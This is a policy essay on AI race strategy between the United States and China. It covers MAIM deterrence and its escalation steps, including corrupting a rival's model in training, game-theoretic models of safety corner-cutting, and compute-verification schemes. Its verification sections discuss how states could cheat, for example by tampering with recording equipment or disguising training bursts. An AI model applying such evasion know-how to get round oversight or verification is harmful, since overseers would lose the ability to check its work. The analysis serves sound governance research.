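Some limits on AI may be hard to divide into unequal shares. Two states could accept different limits on compute, much as the Washington naval treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep five tons of battleships for every three that Japan kept. But a ban on a dangerous kind of research applies equally to both states, and a leading state that expected to win might refuse a ban that it would have accepted in a closer race.

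Some evidence suggests that confidence makes leaders reluctant to accept limits. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models. Ferguson recounts that he told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. Trump signed a weaker version of the order in June. The order concerned American rules for American companies, though, and he might have been just as reluctant to slow them down if China had been close behind. A political group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman opposes regulation, arguing that it would help China overtake the United States.

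During the Cold War, the weaker side often refused limits. The Soviet Union rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964, and Ferguson notes that it was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. He argues that China, by contrast, needs an agreement now because being behind makes it vulnerable to American action. If he is right, the weaker side has a reason to negotiate whether or not its rival knows how far behind it is.

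A shortage of chips also need not weaken a state in negotiations. China obtained the H20 reversal while short of compute, and according to Lutnick, its control of rare-earth magnets helped. For a state with that kind of leverage, a more exact count of its chips might make little difference.

### Who has a reason to attack

A state that attacks preventively fears what its rival will become if left alone, so the side that looks likely to win is in the most danger. Suppose each of two states would lose 100 if the other gained a decisive lead in AI. Attacking the rival's data centres has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, but the attacker suffers 30 in damage from retaliation. An attack therefore reduces the attacker's expected loss from a rival win by 50 multiplied by the chance that the rival would otherwise win, and is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60%.

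| State deciding whether to attack | Chance it gives its rival of winning | What an attack would save | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that overrates the laggard | 65% | 32.5 | Yes |
| Leader that knows of the laggard's shortfall | 20% | 10 | No |
| Laggard that is unsure how far ahead the leader is | 50% | 25 | No |
| Laggard that knows how far ahead the leader is | 80% | 40 | Yes |

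In an AI race, the laggard becomes safer by revealing its shortfall, while a leader that reveals its lead puts itself in danger. This reverses Teng's argument because the leader may not yet have the means to deter others. Its data centres are valuable for what they will produce later, and a rival can attack them before then.

The result depends on how much the leader would lose by attacking. If the loss were 8 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 16%, and the leader would attack even after learning of the shortfall. The loss might be that small for covert sabotage, or for bombing a country that could not hit back. China's nuclear weapons would make an open attack on its data centres extremely dangerous however few chips were inside, but a smaller state with a shortfall of compute would not have that protection.

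Weakness has not protected states whose rivals feared a particular weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iraq and Iran were far behind their attackers, but even a few nuclear weapons would have made them a serious threat. AI might have similar thresholds. If the leader feared any model that could help design a biological weapon, it would care whether the laggard could build such a model at all, and would not be reassured that the laggard was a year behind.

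The leading side sometimes holds back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and knew the Soviets were working on their own. Ferguson credits American self-restraint. But the United States had few bombs at first and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe, so holding back may have taken less restraint than it seems.

These cases involve nuclear weapons, whose effects governments understood. No government is known to have attacked a rival because of a compute gap in either direction, so how a revealed shortfall would affect the risk of attack is conjecture.

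### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for dealing with this danger also treats the leading project as the target. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the winner could dominate everyone else and a careless winner might lose control of it. It would sabotage the rival's project first. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

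The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat works differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The response can escalate in steps:

1. Spies watch the rival's project.
2. Covert saboteurs interfere with it, for example by corrupting a model during training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
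4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting near the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down. On their account, an "intelligence recursion" most deserves this response. In such a recursion, AI systems do AI research without humans, and each generation builds the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this arrangement more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also propose inspections, eventually with the help of AI, because a state that can't tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots may destroy the wrong one. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give each side the leverage to demand inspections.

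Under MAIM, transparency mainly benefits the side that is behind, because it lets the laggard see whether the leader is about to win, and stop it if so. But a list of data centre sites is more dangerous to the laggard. Suppose the laggard has 5 large data centres and the leader has 35 of the same size. An attack on five sites would eliminate all of the laggard's compute but only a seventh of the leader's. The leader is more endangered by evidence of its rapid progress. Since satellites can already find most large sites, the leader probably has more left to hide.

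That makes it hard to see why a leader would agree to inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse them when the inspector could use its findings in a conflict, as it is supposed to be able to do under MAIM.

### Can a rival see enough?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, accepts the logic of MAIM but doubts that states can watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest to observe, but better algorithms may matter just as much. Officials in two American administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1, which had needed much less computing infrastructure than American models. Progress may also happen faster than spies can report it, and may be spread across many companies and sites. Spying can itself start a conflict, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can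 probably also steal its methods.

Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make about China. Suppose China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. The United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. Or American spies might miss a new model design and let China win. If missing a real threat would be catastrophic, a government may attack on poor evidence. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to attack first.

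He also points out that a state making rapid progress would want to look slow. China, for example, might spread false information understating how advanced it was, to avoid sabotage. The Chinese army did something similar in Korea in 1950. If leaders may be pretending to lag, a laggard that honestly admits a shortfall is harder to believe. This weakens the protection that disclosure offered in the attack example, where the leader believed what it saw.

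The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state can enforce a limit only if it can tell when its rival has crossed it. But AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no single moment that would justify an attack. MIRI also finds the call for transparency circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish something they need inspections to see. MIRI would set the limits much earlier, for instance on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because these activities are easier to monitor.

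### Would the threat deter anyone?

Even a state that saw everything its rival was doing might not be able to stop it. Developers save copies of their models as they train them, so they can return to an undamaged version after sabotage. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them down without stopping them. Such games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, but they raise the possibility that sabotage would become a routine part of the race.

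Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether threatening to attack a state's AI project would give that state a reason to abandon it. Giving in means losing the project anyway, so if the attack would do no other damage, the state is no worse off defying the threat and keeps the project if the attack fails. To give the state a reason to comply, the attacker would have to threaten something beyond the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

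Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive advantage, since the American and Chinese AI programmes are probably only months apart. If they are right, a preventive attack would have little to prevent. Wildeford argues against the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence, since poor visibility would tempt states to attack early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They answer Wildeford and Delaney that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI was doing all the research. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, though other critics have suggested days or weeks.

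They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise limit. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with one. The threat could still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protecting its data centres. If the state refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

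The reply is right that MAIM did not create these dangers, but this does not show that the proposal would reduce them. The power grid is also an imperfect comparison, because anyone can notice a blackout, while a rival would need spies or cooperation to see a recursion inside a company's computers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions of MAIM need verification, and they hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to provide it, but that fear could also lead states to hide their projects better.

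### The losing side strikes first

A laggard might act without seeing a recursion. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler on AI Prospects, warns that a state which believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing may take extreme measures. The essay raises the possibility of a nuclear explosion high above the rival's territory, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The attacker would be gambling that its rival would not respond with a deadlier strike. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

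Ferguson thinks China has reason for this fear. Xi might reasonably expect the United States to act before China finishes building up its forces, he argues, and American cyber capabilities have made that fear worse. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, and China had nothing to match it. Ferguson suggests that China might respond by asserting control over the waters around Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties, which would leave the United States to decide whether to use force.

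His argument combines two motives for a Chinese attack. China might attack pre-emptively because it expected an imminent American cyberattack, or preventively because the American lead was growing. Reassurance about American intentions could reduce the first danger but would do less about the second, because China would still have to worry about what a future American government might do with a larger lead.

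There is little evidence that Beijing thinks this way. Ferguson cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which calls for defensive measures: research into the risks of new technologies and special protection for strategic assets. Beijing has also refused to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s, which it probably wouldn't do if it expected to lose everything within months for lack of chips. The refusal fits better with a plan to compete over many years, though a government preparing for a war that would cut off foreign supplies might also want to stop relying on them.

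If there is a real danger that the laggard will attack, hiding its shortfall does little to prevent it. The laggard already knows how weak it is, and it becomes more tempted to attack when it learns how strong the leader has become. Revealing the shortfall could still do harm indirectly, because a leader that understood how desperate its rival was might strike first. But the leader's own announcements are more likely to lead to an attack, since Chinese officials can read what an American company publishes about the size of the lead it hopes to lock in.

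### What attacks on data centres show

Data centres are easy to damage. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

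The attacks took place in a war that had started for other reasons, so they are not evidence that a lead or a shortfall in compute provokes an attack. They do support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground.

A country's AI capability is much harder to destroy. Losing Colossus 2, the largest American site, would remove less than a tenth of American compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. It could ruin a training run that depended on that site, but the owner could restart the run elsewhere from a saved copy. A laggard with fewer sites would have less compute left after such a loss.

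Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at the American think tank RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that a more resilient AI industry, with systems that are harder to knock out, would help to deter conflict. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

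This conflicts with MAIM, which discourages states from heavily protecting their data centres because rivals might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience has an advantage over secrecy for the laggard, since backup sites and spare chips would still help after a rival had found the laggard's data centres. But they require money and compute, and a laggard has less of both.

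## What hidden capability does to the safety of a race

A leader that learns its rival is far behind might also slow down and take more care with its own AI. A government that fears losing a race has a reason to skip tests, and a careless winner could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the loser. A laggard that hides its shortfall may therefore keep the leader moving dangerously fast.

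### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised it for two states racing to build a powerful but dangerous military technology. The models use these quantities:

- Capability (x) is how good a state is at developing the technology. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ.
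- Safety investment (s) is how much care the state takes, from 0 to 1. If that state wins, it is also the chance that the technology works without a disaster.
- Performance (k) is capability minus safety investment, so every precaution slows the state down.
- Enmity (η) is how much a state minds a safe victory by its rival. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η.
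- Decisiveness (m) is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race.

In the original model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that the first state's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. By that reasoning, an AI race would be more decisive if progress came from running known methods on more chips than if it depended on undiscovered algorithms.

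### When both sides know the gap

Suppose the race is fully decisive, enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by 0.45. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.55. The leader therefore has to set its safety low enough that the laggard would rather lose than make the cut needed to win.

That level is 0.5. To win against it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.05, leaving it less than a 5% chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of getting 0.1, an expected value of 0.05, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so at a gap of 0.9 the leader can take every precaution.

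The table compares this with a race in which decisiveness is only 5, found by solving the same model.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, fully decisive | Laggard's payoff, fully decisive | Chance of disaster, decisiveness 5 | Laggard's payoff, decisiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 0.05 | 44% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.10 | 15% | 0.15 |

In the fully decisive race, the laggard is going to lose anyway, so the most it can hope for is a careful winner. It does better the further behind it is, because a larger lead makes the leader more careful. When luck matters more, falling behind costs the laggard some of its chance of winning, and the leader's extra caution doesn't make up for that.

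In both races, the laggard does worse when the leader overrates it, which is the opposite of what the argument for secrecy implies. Suppose a laggard that is 0.9 behind convinces the leader that the gap is only 0.45. In the fully decisive race, the leader cuts its safety from 1 to 0.5, and the laggard's payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.05. At a decisiveness of 5, the payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.08, because a leader that hurries is harder to beat and more likely to cause a disaster.

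### When capability is secret

Secrecy does not always make the leader overrate the laggard. If each state knows only its own capability, it has to choose one level of safety for all the rivals it might face. In a fully decisive race that level is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A strong state can be careful because it will probably win. A weak state can win only against an even weaker rival, so any race it might win is close, and it cuts corners on safety.

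Whether this helps the laggard depends on how far behind it is. With enmity at 0.9, a leader whose capability is 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.63 if it cannot see its rival's capability, which gives the laggard a payoff of 0.063.

| Laggard's capability | Laggard's payoff if both know the gap | Laggard's payoff if each knows only its own capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.063 |

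In this model, a laggard more than about 53% as capable as the leader gains from secrecy, because the leader would be more reckless if it knew how close the race was. Weaker laggards gain from revealing their capability, and the weakest have the most to gain. This threshold holds as long as the leader isn't so capable that it would take every precaution anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered a case in which no state knows its own capability or any other state's. This might describe researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the technology will be to build. In this case, every state chooses the same level of safety. None knows that it is weak or that the race is close, so none has a strong reason to cut corners.

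The next table averages over all possible pairs of states in a fully decisive race, with enmity still at 0.9.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. If capabilities vary widely, public information is more dangerous than private information, because it makes a race dangerous whenever the two states are close in capability. With private information, the race becomes dangerous only if the winner is weak, which is less likely because both states must then be weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can be an "information hazard", true information that does harm by spreading.

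### Why decisiveness changes the answer

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on decisiveness. For a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, they calculated that the risk of disaster is lower with public information than with private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and higher when it is above.

Two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), which is 0.37 at a decisiveness of 6 and 0.74 at 3. Below about 2.2, both take every precaution. Close rivals therefore quickly become more careful as luck becomes more important. States that know their capabilities are far apart also compete less. But if capabilities are secret, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is too far ahead to catch, so it keeps taking risks.

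The paper also gives a formula for when public information is more dangerous in a fully decisive race, but the formula appears to contain an error. It cubes the term (η + 1), whereas the equations in Armstrong and colleagues' report imply that it should be squared when capabilities vary widely. At the values used for the chart, those equations give a risk of about 49.5% under both kinds of information, so the extra danger from public information has almost disappeared by the time the race is fully decisive. The crossing near 6 comes from separate numerical calculations, so the error does not necessarily affect it.

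Nobody has measured how decisive an AI race is, and the crossing point would move if enmity or the spread of capabilities changed. So the model cannot show whether the United States and China would be safer if they knew more about each other's AI. But it does give a reason to expect the answer to change over time, because a race should become more decisive as researchers learn what works.

The atomic bomb is the paper's example of such a change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important fission results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and tested the first bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

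Germany's weakness was secret during the race to build the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. His statement is good evidence that a country's hidden weakness can speed up a rival, but it doesn't show that disclosure would have slowed the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

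### South Africa and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases. Their examples of secret gaps are the missile gap, which was large, and South Africa's nuclear programme, where the gap was small. Their examples of public gaps are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the gap was large, and the space race, where it was small. The model predicts that close rivals will be more careful if they don't know how close they are.

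South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled its first weapon in 1979, had built five more by 1990 and then dismantled them. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first weapon thermonuclear, which is doubtful, since South Africa's bombs were simpler fission devices.) The United States was suspicious because South Africa would not let inspectors into its reactors, and it stopped selling South Africa nuclear fuel. But the programme provoked only a moderate international response and did not lead any rival to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that secrecy prevented a race.

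The South African case fits the model poorly. South Africa was not close to the superpowers in nuclear capability, and they were not racing it. Its neighbours had no comparable programmes to speed up. The paper reports an absence of proliferation, whereas the model predicts how carefully states build a technology. South Africa did benefit from secrecy, but mainly by avoiding isolation and retaliation, which the model does not include. The case is better evidence for the ordinary argument that a weak state should hide a weapons programme from stronger ones.

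Sputnik is a better example of a country hurrying after it learned that a rival was slightly ahead. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American one. After the launch, he gave new priority to the much-delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

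It is less clear that the United States became less safe. A failed satellite launch is not a disaster for both sides, and the paper accepts that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. American leaders may also have been reacting to Soviet boasts about missiles, which Sputnik made more believable.

In the treaty example, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil did not race for the bomb because everyone knew how far behind they were. They also describe the stockpiles of most nuclear powers as public, but most of these states do not publish their totals. The four examples show what the model's predictions might look like in practice, but they can't test them because there is only one case for each combination of gap and information.

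### What the laggard might still want to hide

In this model, a leader that learns it is far ahead can respond only by becoming more careful. Real leaders have other options, and some of these restore the laggard's reason for secrecy.

Coercion is the most important omission. In the fully decisive example, the laggard gains 0.05, or a twentieth of the value of winning, from correcting the leader's belief about the gap from 0.45 to 0.9. If the leader responded with sanctions that hurt the laggard by more than that, the laggard would do better to stay silent. The gain is so small because enmity is high. If enmity were 0.5, losing to a fully careful leader would be worth 0.5 to the laggard instead of 0.1. So states with bitter rivals, which have the strongest reason to fear pressure, also gain the least from a rival's caution.

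A laggard that might be attacked has a reason to hide where its data centres are, but not necessarily how few it has, because a rival may be less tempted to attack preventively if it knows the laggard is far behind.

The model also fixes each state's capability from the start, so nobody can steal it. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates that spying probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Theft mostly threatens the leader, which has more worth stealing. But a laggard whose one advantage is a better algorithm has reason to protect that algorithm, even if it is willing to reveal its shortage of chips.

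Lying is the biggest problem for the model's case for openness. Suppose the true gap is 0.45, but the laggard convinces the leader that it is 0.9. The leader takes every precaution, and the laggard overtakes it with a safety level of just under 0.55. The laggard's payoff rises from 0.05 to almost 0.55. Because a laggard can gain so much by pretending to be weak, it needs proof to be believed, and the model's public case assumes that both sides already have that proof.

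### Laggards who gamble

Even a laggard that everyone knows to be behind may take risks rather than accept defeat. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

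In the race with a decisiveness of 5, such a laggard chooses a safety level of 0.36 at a gap of 0.45, while the leader chooses 0.66. The laggard wins about a third of the time but causes nearly half of the disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser tests its technology too, so its carelessness can cause a disaster even if it never wins. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's choices matter more, whatever the two sides know about each other.

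*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

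These patterns come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to produce chance results than tests planned in advance. Careless participants also endangered only themselves, whereas a careless government would endanger its rival too. But if governments behave the same way, telling a laggard exactly how far behind it is could make it more reckless. That would give the leader another reason to keep its lead secret, but it would not give the laggard another reason to hide its shortfall.

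### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

Many race models leave out secrecy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) asks whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but takes the frontrunner's advantage as given. Neither can show what a laggard would gain by hiding its capabilities.

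*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does include secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

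If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. At levels in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Secrecy makes it harder to keep to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. A firm that secretly sped up could then build a lead before its rival responded. For example, if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm would be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival noticed. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

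The model assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. This may be too optimistic, since an AI system could do harm inside the company that built it. Without that assumption, secret progress would be more dangerous for the cheating firm too, which might discourage some cheating.

Hidden strength matters in this model because a leader can safely slow down only if it is confident that the laggard is not secretly catching up. A laggard that wants the leader to slow down therefore has to show that it is not catching up, but the evidence may also reveal how far behind it is.

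## Proving compliance without showing weakness

Evidence that a lagging state is not secretly catching up could reveal where its data centres are and how few chips it has. Hiding the locations protects the chips from attack and hiding the total protects a bluff about its strength, but a method that hides one may not hide the other. In their 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Harack and colleagues note that armed forces that depend on AI will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, and that verification might inadvertently reveal that a state is bluffing about its power.

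### Missiles that satellites could count but not find

In the 1970s, American nuclear planners worked on how to hide the locations of missiles. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to spread 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own group of 23 shelters, and a truck would visit all 23 and follow the same procedure at each, so that observers couldn't tell where it had left the missile.

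The Soviet Union also needed a way to check that each group held only one missile. Workers would assemble the missile in view of satellites and take it into the group along a road that they then blocked. For later checks, crews would open hatches in the shelter roofs so that satellites could see that 22 of the 23 were empty, then close them and shuffle the missile again. Opening one group at a time would briefly expose one of the 200 missiles, but an attacker would still need at least 4,600 warheads to hit the whole force.

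President Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981, so nobody learned whether the hatches would have satisfied Moscow. The plan would have revealed the total number of missiles, which suited the United States because it wanted the Soviet Union to know that it had 200 of them. A state bluffing about its numbers could not have used this plan.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was in force from 2011 to February 2026. Twice a year, each side declared how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had deployed and at which bases. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

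Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were reserved for bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. The inspections covered only declared missiles, so each side still relied on satellites and spies to find any others at secret sites.

New START required each side to declare its total deployed forces, but not the positions of its submarines at sea. In September 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, compared with 659 for the United States. Russia could tolerate disclosing the smaller number because it had slightly more deployed warheads, and American satellites had already counted its silos and bombers. The disclosure would have hurt Russia much more if the United States had been overestimating its forces.

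### Sealing the records of a training run

An AI agreement might limit what chips do as well as how many a state has, and satellites can't see what a chip is doing. Harack and colleagues describe how one state, the prover, could show another, the verifier, that its computations followed a rule:

1. Both sides inspect the prover's data centre and install equipment that records the code and data passing through it.
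2. The equipment turns each record into a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the record. Nobody can work back from the string to the record, and any change to the record would produce a different string. The verifier receives only the strings.
3. Later, the prover sends the records to a neutral data centre. Both sides have helped to build and inspect it, but neither can see the data inside.
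4. The neutral centre recalculates the strings. If they match, the prover has supplied the true records.
5. The centre tests the records against the rule, tells both sides the result and deletes the records.

The verifier can keep its tests secret too, which makes it harder for the prover to prepare for them.

Ideally, the verifier would learn only whether the prover kept the rule, but a real system would probably leak more. If the equipment produced a string for every step of training, for example, the number of strings would show how much work the site was doing. The prover could wait to submit its records until they were less sensitive, but a six-month delay would give it six months to break the rule before anyone found out.

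To cheat, a state could tamper with the recording equipment or run the forbidden computation somewhere else. That equipment could be built into the AI chips. Some chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read and produces a signed statement of what ran there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the version on Nvidia's H100 the most relevant, because the sealed area is on the AI chip. But it says confidential computing still "requires R&D" before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on it.

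China would also have to trust that an American company had not hidden a back door in the chip, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

They see more promise in separate recording devices on the network cables. These could use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could make together or test more easily. With a focused effort, states might have such devices in as little as several months, though proving that they work across large data centres would take longer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method of this kind. It would provide evidence of what a cluster of chips had done, but the paper does not address how to stop a state from using an undeclared cluster.

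Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the neutral data centre. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state could publish one showing that a training run followed the rules. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which has mostly limited the technique to small models.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The remaining work they listed included building the network devices and drawing up a realistic plan for the neutral centre.

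### Reading the electricity supply

A less intrusive method is to measure the electricity a chip uses. Training a model and answering customers' questions draw power in different patterns, so a sensor on the power supply might show whether the chip is doing what its owner says. The sensor never handles the model or its data, but it could still reveal how busy the chips are, which the weaker side might want to hide.

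*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea on a real Nvidia H200. The measurements cover training, answering questions, work unrelated to AI, and the most obvious way to cheat, which is to hide bursts of training in a chip that is supposed to be serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies the wider family of methods for identifying a chip's work from physical signals.

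Inspecting a data centre is much harder than testing one chip in a laboratory. An owner who knew what the sensors measured could disguise training by slowing it down or running meaningless calculations. But these disguises waste computing time, so even an imperfect sensor could make cheating less efficient.

### Data centres in shipping containers

The closest equivalent to the MX shelters is a data centre that a state can move and hide. Harack and colleagues suggest building small ones in ordinary shipping containers. Engineers from both sides would inspect the chips at a shared facility, then seal the container and fit it with sensors that detect tampering. The owner could take the container anywhere, and it would keep reporting what its chips were doing through a network the owner ran to disguise where the signals came from. If a container stopped reporting for too long, the owner would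 have to bring it back for another inspection.

The verifier might try to locate the containers through the containers' own sensors. It could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when each container registered it, and repeat this from a few other places to calculate where they all were. Shielding, less precise sensors and blurred timestamps would make this harder. Repairs are also a problem, since AI chips fail often and opening a container breaks its seal.

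Electricity use would also be hard to hide. An Nvidia rack of 72 advanced chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so a container with four such racks would use as much power as nearly 400 American homes and give off as much heat. Harack and colleagues call their proposal "highly speculative".

They also suggest that states could train models only at large, known sites and use containers only to run finished models. A state that began to break the agreement would put its training sites at risk, but an attack on those sites would not destroy its ability to use the AI it already had. This would make a surprise attack less tempting.

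Containers protect chips from attack, but the owner can't use them to bluff about how many chips they hold. The verifier inspects every container before it leaves, so it knows exactly how many chips the owner has put inside.

### What inspectors carry home

Human inspectors could start work sooner than most of these devices, and any agreement would need some inspectors to check equipment and seals. Inspectors from neutral countries could report only whether a state had complied, but they would still remember what they saw, and a rival might recruit them. The CIA used UN inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence, so a weak state would have good reason to doubt promises of neutrality. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that future inspectors would be less likely to see it.

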